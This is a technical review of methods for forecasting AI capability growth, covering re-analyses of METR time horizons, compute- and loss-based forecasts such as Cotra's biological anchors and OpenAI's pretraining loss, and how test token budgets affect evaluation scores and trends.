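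Failures on longer tasks can lower a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the blogger shash42, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting between two and four hours, and fitting the curve to those failures as well lowered its horizon.

Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others, such as a rolling average, assumed no formula. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, changes of that size could delay a forecast based on the 50% horizon by just over two months and bring forward one based on the 80% horizon by 3.6 months.

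Barry tested how well each curve predicted by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curve and comparing its predictions with the results he had left out. METR's own formula, modified slightly to give every system the same slope, predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about eight hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published figure. The shared slope also makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every system, so the two horizons must double at the same rate.

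The choice of tasks affected Opus 4.6's estimated horizon more than the shared slope did. METR has made 34 of the 228 tasks public. Dropping them changed most systems' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to seven hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

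### A curve that bends

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time, using its results for 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks. Their first model is:

logit of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the human time, α is the system's ability and β is a slope shared by all systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In the shared-slope version of METR's formula, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a single spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, for all 26 systems. They did not allow the curve to fall, so a longer task never counted as easier on average. Barry had also tried splines, but they did not improve on the shared slope, probably because he fitted a separate spline to each system.

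Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and lets tasks from the same family resemble each other. It also accounts for repeated runs of the same task. In METR's data, a system either passed every run of a task or failed every run in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, that figure would be about 60%. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of eight different tasks.

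The fitted curve is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. This is why they consider an advance from three minutes to 30 so much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, which falls on a steeper part of the curve.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two new models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from a fit to the other four. They compared the models with the shared-slope fit under 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models predicted better than the shared-slope fit on all 12, and the shared-slope fit had done better than METR's original method on 11. The evidence for the new models' improvement comes from pooling the systems, because the improvement for most individual systems was too small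 to distinguish from chance.

The largest revisions are to six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so a forecast that starts from the current frontier is almost unaffected. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

They also found that METR's published horizons match the abilities in their second model almost perfectly once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match that model's own horizons. In practice, METR's straight line seems to estimate a system's general ability on the suite and express it in minutes. This is reassuring for the trend, because the flat region hasn't produced a false leap in METR's chart. But it is also a reason not to take a published four-minute horizon literally as the length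 of task that a system completes half the time.

The shape of the curve beyond 30 hours matters more for forecasts, and METR's 228 tasks contain no evidence about it. If ability keeps improving at the same pace but each doubling of task length beyond 27 hours adds only half as much difficulty as before, the wait for month-long tasks would shrink from nine and a half months to less than five. If each doubling adds twice as much difficulty, the wait would grow to 19 months. Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep stretch is quite plausible, and that checks on a straight-line model would not reveal it.

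### Errors in the human times

The human times are another source of error. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor was four for lengths that researchers had estimated rather than timed. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are often partly due to chance. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest systems.

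Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction lowered the standard curve's estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the shared-slope estimate by 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. When he also removed the public tasks, the estimates fell to between five and six hours, near the bottom of the 95% interval that Cotra quoted for the system. Barry cautions that the correction is very uncertain. In his simulations, doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

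METR averages only the times of people's successful attempts, so a task that half of the people failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. In a re-analysis dated 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

The table converts these changes into months, again by counting doublings. The rows for a shared slope, private tasks and noise apply to Opus 4.6.

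| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon | Shift at a 3.6-month doubling time | Shift at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.3–2.0 months earlier | 2.5–3.9 months earlier |
| Use one slope for all systems | 30% lower | 1.9 months later | 3.6 months later |
| Correct for noisy human times | 25–40% lower | 1.5–2.7 months later | 2.9–5.2 months later |
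| Use only private tasks | 40% lower | 2.7 months later | 5.2 months later |
| Assume a systematic error in human times | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4.3 months either way | 8.4 months either way |

If these effects carry over to the November horizon of 27 hours, counting failed attempts would move the date for month-long tasks from early September 2027 to July. A 2.3-fold systematic error would move it to late April 2027 or mid-January 2028, depending on the direction of the error. The corrections for failures and noise partly cancel, because the noise correction lowers the horizon by 36% and the failure correction raises it by 28% to 47%. Together they would leave the horizon 6% to 18% lower and delay the date by no more than about a month. This estimate is rough because the two corrections come from separate analyses and may overlap.

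The table is based on an unchanged doubling time, which is reasonable only if an error affects old and new systems alike. Barry found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so his correction lowers the end of the trend but not its beginning. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and 35 months later Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 4.7 months. Barry's corrected figure for Opus 4.6, seven hours 38 minutes, raises the doubling time to 5.1 months. If the forecast for month-long tasks is extrapolated from these two systems, the correction delays it by about five months, three from the lower starting point and two from the slower rate.

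ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but could not test one bias that might change them further. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would understate how long a typical professional would take. This error would grow with the length of the task. Suppose the times are correct for one-minute tasks, but tasks measured at 16 hours would really take a typical professional 32 hours, with the error rising steadily in between. The shortest and longest tasks would then be 10.9 doublings apart instead of 9.9, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.3 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

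### The same horizons, a different trend

A stable doubling time doesn't show that growth is exponential. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a Bayesian version of item response theory to fit four differently shaped trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

The choice of shape would have little effect on the 2027 date but a large effect on later dates. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Compared with steady doubling from a 27-hour horizon, this would bring forward a horizon of one working month by less than a month, and a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) by about five months.

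Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too high. An error of that size equals 3.3 doublings, or 12 months of progress at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Barry's alternative curves mostly raised the same horizons. The re-analyses therefore disagree on the direction of the error, and a forecast at 80% success is much less secure than one at 50%.

The largest change in the estimated growth rate came from redefining the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each system's success rate with that of humans, which also falls as tasks get longer. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the two rates are equal. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and the paper projected parity with humans in roughly 2026 or 2027.

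The faster rate does not require faster improvement in AI. When two curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. If the human curve were 72% as steep as the AI curves, each doubling of the ordinary horizon would move the crossing point by about 3.6 doublings, enough to produce the reported difference. The crossing point also depends on how often people fail long tasks, and any error in the human slope would be magnified too. A doubling time of 1.9 months cannot replace METR's figure in a forecast for month-long tasks, because the two rates describe different quantities.

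### Working out human times from AI results

Because timing people is expensive, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to use AI systems' successes and failures to infer how long tasks take people. They combined METR's results on its original 170 tasks with results from four other benchmarks covering software fixes, machine-learning competitions, professional work and cybersecurity challenges. They then used an item response model to estimate each task's difficulty and each system's ability.

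The resulting scale has no units, so they used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes. The logarithm of human time rose almost linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks that took people 2.26 times as long. They could then estimate a human time for any task on the scale, including those nobody had timed.

They checked the conversion on the cybersecurity challenges, for which the fastest human solving times were available. The estimates were between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3% of the challenges, but explained less than half of the variation (R² = 0.45). The check excluded challenges that no AI system had solved, so it provides little evidence about how well the conversion works for tasks that AI systems cannot yet do, where it matters most for forecasts.

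Liu and colleagues then took the best system in each two-month period and converted its ability into a horizon. The horizons doubled about every six months, close to the 196 days METR estimated for the period since 2019. At a six-month doubling time, the November horizon of 27 hours would grow to a working month in March 2028, six months later than at a doubling time of 3.6 months. But their data end with systems from late 2025, so they can't show whether growth has sped up since.

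The two estimates share important evidence, although *BRIDGE* describes this result as independent validation of METR's trend. The conversion into minutes relies entirely on METR's human times. If those times exaggerated the difference between easy and hard tasks, and a unit of difficulty really corresponded to a factor of 2.0 in human time, the doubling time would be about seven months instead of six. The early part of the trend also depends on results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first GPT-4, all of which come from METR's runs.

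The later part is more independent. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 enter the analysis only through other benchmarks. Systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have results on both METR's tasks and other benchmarks, connect them to the older systems. The agreement is therefore evidence that the growth in horizons isn't specific to METR's tasks.

The two methods agree less well on the level of the horizon. Liu and colleagues rank Opus 4.5 first and put the leading horizon at roughly two hours, while METR's original suite gave Opus 4.5 four hours 49 minutes. The estimates differ by a factor of 2.4, which is equivalent to four and a half months of progress at the faster doubling time and about as large as the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered. Some of the difference may arise because *BRIDGE*'s only evidence for Opus 4.5 comes from software fixes attempted at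 a medium setting.

### The limits of the task suite

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the changes he made to the analysis. METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, reflect part of this uncertainty, because METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the task families, tasks and attempts it already has. The intervals therefore indicate how much a horizon would vary with another selection of similar tasks, but not how it would change if the suite included kinds of work it now leaves out.

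Even within software, METR had little data on the task lengths that mattered most. shash42 pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, in which METR was measuring the leading systems' progress during 2025. Fitting a different curve may make better or worse use of those results, but it can't make up for having so few tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are representative of real ones. Their tests on left-out families can't check this assumption, because those families come from the same suite. A fit could predict every held-out result correctly and still give the wrong date for AI that can carry out a month-long project at a company. Finding that date would require results from projects of that kind.

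## Training compute and prediction loss as capability measures

Benchmark indices and time horizons depend on tasks that somebody has to write and score. Forecasters can avoid this by tracking training compute or pretraining loss, a base model's error in predicting text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, about 10²³ for GPT-3. Neither measure has a built-in human level, so forecasters have to estimate that level separately to predict when AI will match humans.

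### Effective compute

Compute is useful for forecasting because adding more of it has lowered loss in a regular way. The hosts of the programming podcast CoRecursive describe the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, in which loss falls as a power law in compute, data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by the same percentage, which is 11% if the exponent is 0.05.

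Better algorithms and better data let a company reach the same loss with less computing. Forecasters combine these gains with the growth in hardware:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency multiplier

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so their yearly growth multiplies too. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows almost 11-fold a year and rises a thousandfold in 2.9 years. Without the efficiency gains, that rise would take 5.4 years.

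### Cotra's comparison with biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used effective compute to forecast when companies could train AI that would transform the world as much as human-level AI might. She based her estimates of the required training compute on several biological quantities, including the computing done by a human brain and, at the high end, by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then projected when effective compute would reach a weighted average of these estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the centre of her forecast in the 2050s.

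The biological targets had little effect on the date, though they drew much of the criticism. According to Astral Codex Ten, the result barely changes if only the most plausible one is kept, a human brain that plans over hours or days. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, so a tenfold error in the target moves the date by only 1.8 years.

The growth rate mattered much more. In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's inputs, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, with Epoch AI's figures. The first two numbers in the middle column are approximate.

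| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

About three-quarters of the shortfall, on a log scale, came from algorithms. Most of the rest came from ignoring that companies were training their models for longer. If the target were a trillion times GPT-3's compute, effective compute would reach it in 21.6 years at Cotra's rate and 11.7 years at Epoch AI's.

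Cotra based her efficiency estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two and a half years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. In the trillionfold example, that adjustment adds 3.6 years. But even the unadjusted rate was too slow. Astral Codex Ten attributes the underestimate to the choice of task, since measured algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

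Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

The forecast moved earlier in several steps. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training systems on short tasks, and unexpectedly fast progress. Davidson's update allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030. Correcting the growth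 rates moved the date 13 years earlier, more than adding AI-driven research did.

Changes to the scaling laws had a smaller effect. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra explained that her report had assumed training data should grow as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that data should grow in proportion to N. Because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would need four times as much compute as the old rule implied. At Cotra's growth rate, this would cause a delay of about a year.

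### Epoch AI's estimate from prediction loss

Epoch AI's direct approach, from 2023, derives the human level from loss instead of biology. Even a perfect predictor of human writing would have some loss, because people are not fully predictable. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds that floor is also the average evidence that each token (a word or part of a word) gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model from a person:

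tokens the judge must read = evidence needed ÷ (model's loss − lowest possible loss)

As a language model's prediction loss approaches its minimum possible value, a judge has to read more text to tell the model's writing from a human's. A model whose writing passes as human over the length of a scientific paper could, in principle, do the intellectual work of writing one. Forecasters choose a length, use a scaling law to estimate the compute a model would need to pass as human over that length, and project when that much compute will be available. The compute estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, since a system might do the work well without imitating people perfectly.

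The choice of text length can change the forecast date by many years. If excess loss scales as compute to the power of −0.15, passing as human over a text ten times longer takes 4.6 million times as much compute. That adds six and a half years at Epoch AI's growth rate of 10.7 times a year, and 12 years at Cotra's rate. With an exponent of −0.2, it adds about five years at Epoch AI's rate and nine at Cotra's. A tenfold change in Cotra's target changes the date much less because her target is already an amount of compute.

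### Converting an index into compute

A capability index can also show how quickly algorithms are improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues relate their fitted scale to training compute with a straight line:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k shows how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b represents the quality of its algorithms and data. If two models are trained with the same compute, the one with the higher b is more capable.

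Fitting this line to all models at once could give the wrong k. Newer models tend to be trained with more compute and better algorithms, so k might include gains that came from algorithms. Ho and colleagues instead looked at families of models that share one training recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. Within a family, they attributed differences in capability to compute and took the slope of the line as k.

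They then kept k fixed, calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose at the frontier. The yearly efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls:

yearly efficiency gain = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

The average k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, so the gain is about sixfold a year. The table shows how this gain varies with the choice of family, and how long it would take to reach two kinds of target if physical compute stayed constant. In the last column, 20 ECI points count as 0.84 units.

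| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain a year | Wait for 1,000 times the effective compute | Wait for 20 ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 5.0 years | 3.2 years |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 4.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6 times | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 2.3 years | 2.1 years |

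The choice of model family moves the date by 2.7 years for a compute target, but by only 1.1 years for an index target. With a low k, each increase in compute adds less capability, so algorithms must have improved faster to explain the same past progress. But a thousandfold rise in effective compute then also adds less capability, about 20 ECI points with LLaMA 3.1's slope compared with 33 with LLaMA 2's. Forecasters should therefore check that two studies use the same k before combining a target in effective compute from one with an efficiency gain from the other. This problem affects current forecasts, because the model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) still expresses the level needed to automate coding as an amount of effective compute.

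Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 estimate less than the others but have no strong reason to exclude it. Together, the 95% intervals for the three families range from a factor of one to a factor of 50 per year. A thousandfold gain would take 1.8 years at the upper end of that range, while at the lower end it would require more physical compute.

Other reasonable choices change the central estimate. Including distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of larger ones, lowers it to about five times a year. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, raises it to nine. All these figures depend on the assumption that k is the same for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

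The same line gives a rough idea of how much progress depends on hardware. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in their data from 2023 onwards, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.30. If physical compute had stopped growing, a 20-point gain would have taken 2.8 years instead of 1.5.

### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated efficiency gains from time horizons instead of benchmark scores. Their central estimate is a 3.5-fold gain per year, with a 95% interval from about two to 37. They also estimated that the horizon grows with effective compute to the power of 0.454, so a thousandfold rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon 23-fold, or 4.5 doublings. For the same rise, the conversion from capability to time horizon in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*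 gives a 72-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two results differ by about six months of progress.

Controlled experiments show much slower gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using a public recipe and a public set of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, in different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not have fairly compared models trained on different data. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced compute about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take 11 years.

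The estimate of six times a year could still be right. Patel and Han trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and measured only pretraining. They point out that much research on model design makes larger training runs possible, by preventing failures or saving memory, and that its value hardly shows in small models. Small models may also benefit more from carefully filtered data than large ones. The frontier estimates are less controlled but more relevant to forecasts about frontier systems.

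### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their leading models. OpenAI did so in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI reported the loss under another name, log-perplexity. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

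overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%.

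Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This change is striking because, under a simple power law, steady growth in effective compute would make the yearly falls smaller. Starting from a loss of 0.76, reaching OpenAI's next range would take five to six months at the new rate and 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old one.

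The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump may be a delayed catch-up. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the new rate will not last. A rough alternative is the average rate of decline since GPT-4, which would be about 0.04 a year if a model reached 0.76 in October 2026. At that rate, the middle of OpenAI's next range would be about 20 months away. A few months of data after the bend are not enough to tell which rate will continue.

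The measurements are also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI's admission that the test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort the comparison because longer tokens contain more information and are each harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average and OpenAI did not correct for this, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 with no change in the model's ability, hiding two years of progress at the earlier rate.

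### Why loss on OpenAI's code may not track other abilities

Pretraining loss would have been a poor guide to capability between 2023 and 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was already more than one unit (about 25 ECI points) above GPT-4. Much of that gain came from reasoning models and from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

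In 2026 the disagreement went the other way, with loss breaking from its earlier trend while the ECI and METR's MCI stayed on theirs. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which could explain the disagreement. This is only a hypothesis, but the disagreement is a reason not to apply the sevenfold acceleration to a forecast based on either index.

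OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase. Private code is less likely than public text to be in the training data, but it is a narrow sample. A model could predict this code better because it had learned more about programming, or about how OpenAI's engineers name and arrange things. Neither would necessarily make the model better at biology, law or managing a project.

Loss is also an average over every token, including many that are easy to guess. Suppose one token in 100 requires a difficult decision, and a new model raises the probability it gives to the right choice from 10% to 50%. The loss falls by only 0.016. Raising the probability of each of the other 99 tokens by 1.6%, for instance from 50% to 50.8%, has the same effect. The first improvement could decide whether a program works, while the second might go unnoticed.

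Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objecting that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Lewis's objection that the level is the hardest thing to choose therefore applies to loss too.

### What a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to METR's time horizon if growth in compute slowed. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and how fast algorithms improve depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Training runs and algorithmic efficiency would therefore both grow more slowly.

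Because compute and the horizon both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

These are exponential growth rates, so halving compute growth doubles the horizon's doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues also considered a version in which algorithms depend partly on the number of human researchers. In that version, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

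They checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families that each include models of different sizes. A single slope relating log compute to log horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the models used training compute. But the gains flattened slightly for the largest models, and two families are limited evidence.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, under which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays grow, and a one-week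 horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

Progress since that forecast has made the nearer delays less likely. The table starts from METR's November 2026 horizon of 27 hours and assumes, for illustration, that compute growth halves in January 2028.

| Target | Doubling time before the slowdown | Date with no slowdown | Date with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 167 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 | September 2027 | None |
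| Working month, 167 hours | 7 months | June 2028 | November 2028 | 5 months |
| Working year, 2,000 hours | 3.6 months | October 2028 | Mid-2029 | 9 months |
| Working year, 2,000 hours | 7 months | July 2030 | January 2033 | 30 months |

At the faster rate, systems reach a one-month horizon before the slowdown begins. But the faster rate is a problem for the model. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require compute to grow at nearly twice its earlier exponential rate. If compute did not speed up that much, something else must have contributed, such as faster algorithmic progress or the change in METR's tasks.

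Whitfill and colleagues also exclude a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. If AI labour can replace compute-heavy experiments, slower data-centre construction would delay these dates by less than the model predicts.

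## Test budgets and model settings

A model's score can depend on how much computing the evaluator lets it use during a test. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps using tools, uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or acts, and most tests stop it after a fixed number. Evaluators also choose the software that connects the model to its tools, how much the model reasons before it acts (its effort setting) and whether to count its best or its typical attempt. All these choices affect the scores before anyone averages them or fits a scale to them.

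### What happened when evaluators raised the limit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published experiments with much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in five of those attempts the software told it whether each answer was right. Models could submit answers repeatedly. When an attempt became too long to process at once, they replaced their older steps with summaries.

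The table shows the average gain from the largest budget that published evaluations typically use to the budget AISI allowed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
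| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a much larger figure for the two software benchmarks, a gain of about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. Both figures can be right, because some published evaluations of these benchmarks already allow several million tokens. The 25% gain is therefore a poor guide to how much those evaluations understate performance.

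The gains also depend on a generous scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model could not identify which one. Allowing more than one submission raised scores by 6 to 17 points, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam.

Larger budgets made a clearer difference in cybersecurity. AISI gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 tasks in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The models could not solve about 8% of the tasks with fewer than ten million tokens. With fewer than 30 million, no model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

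AISI also calculated time horizons at 80% success for the 71 exercises. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours and made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

Using the middle of each range, a forecaster would estimate that systems will reach a 167-hour horizon on this kind of work in about 17 months with the smaller budget and just over five months with the larger one. About seven months of the 11-month difference come from the starting level and four from the rate. Both forecasts extend far beyond the data, since the longest horizon in either trend is 14 hours.

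The budget doesn't explain every change in AISI's trend. With the limit fixed at 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

### How a fixed budget bends a trend

AISI compared the time humans need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It reports that the two rise roughly in proportion, though its rounded examples suggest that tokens rise faster, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week of work. In either case, a fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, and the newest systems are the most likely to solve those.

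Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour of human work and the limit is 2.5 million tokens per task. It can't finish any task that would take a human longer than two and a half hours. If the best system's true horizon grows from one hour to eight in a year, it doubles three times, or once every four months. The limit doesn't change the old system's measured horizon, because that system would have failed the longer tasks anyway, but it caps the new system's at two and a half hours. The horizon therefore seems to double only 1.3 times, or once every nine months.

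McFadyen and colleagues found signs of this pattern on FrontierMath, where Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at smaller budgets than most later models, but that evidence comes from only 12 tasks. Across the benchmarks, newer models mainly solved more tasks, and did so more reliably. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, which has the opposite effect, because a more efficient system gets further before it reaches the limit. A fixed budget understates progress when the length of the tasks systems can solve grows faster than their efficiency.

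Raising the budget only for new systems would create the opposite error, because the trend would then reflect larger budgets as well as better models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing old and new models over the same wide range of budgets.

A low token limit can still help by keeping tasks hard enough to separate systems. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure ability, mentions that AISI once kept the 2.5-million-token limit because systems succeeded so often without it that no time horizon could be calculated. The result, however, described what systems could do with few tokens.

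### Where more computing stops helping

METR's time horizons seem less sensitive to the token budget, at least for systems from 2025. In February, METR (2026) raised Opus 4.5's limit from eight million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary horizon barely changed. This test covered one model on one set of tasks, and AISI's results suggest that later models would gain more.

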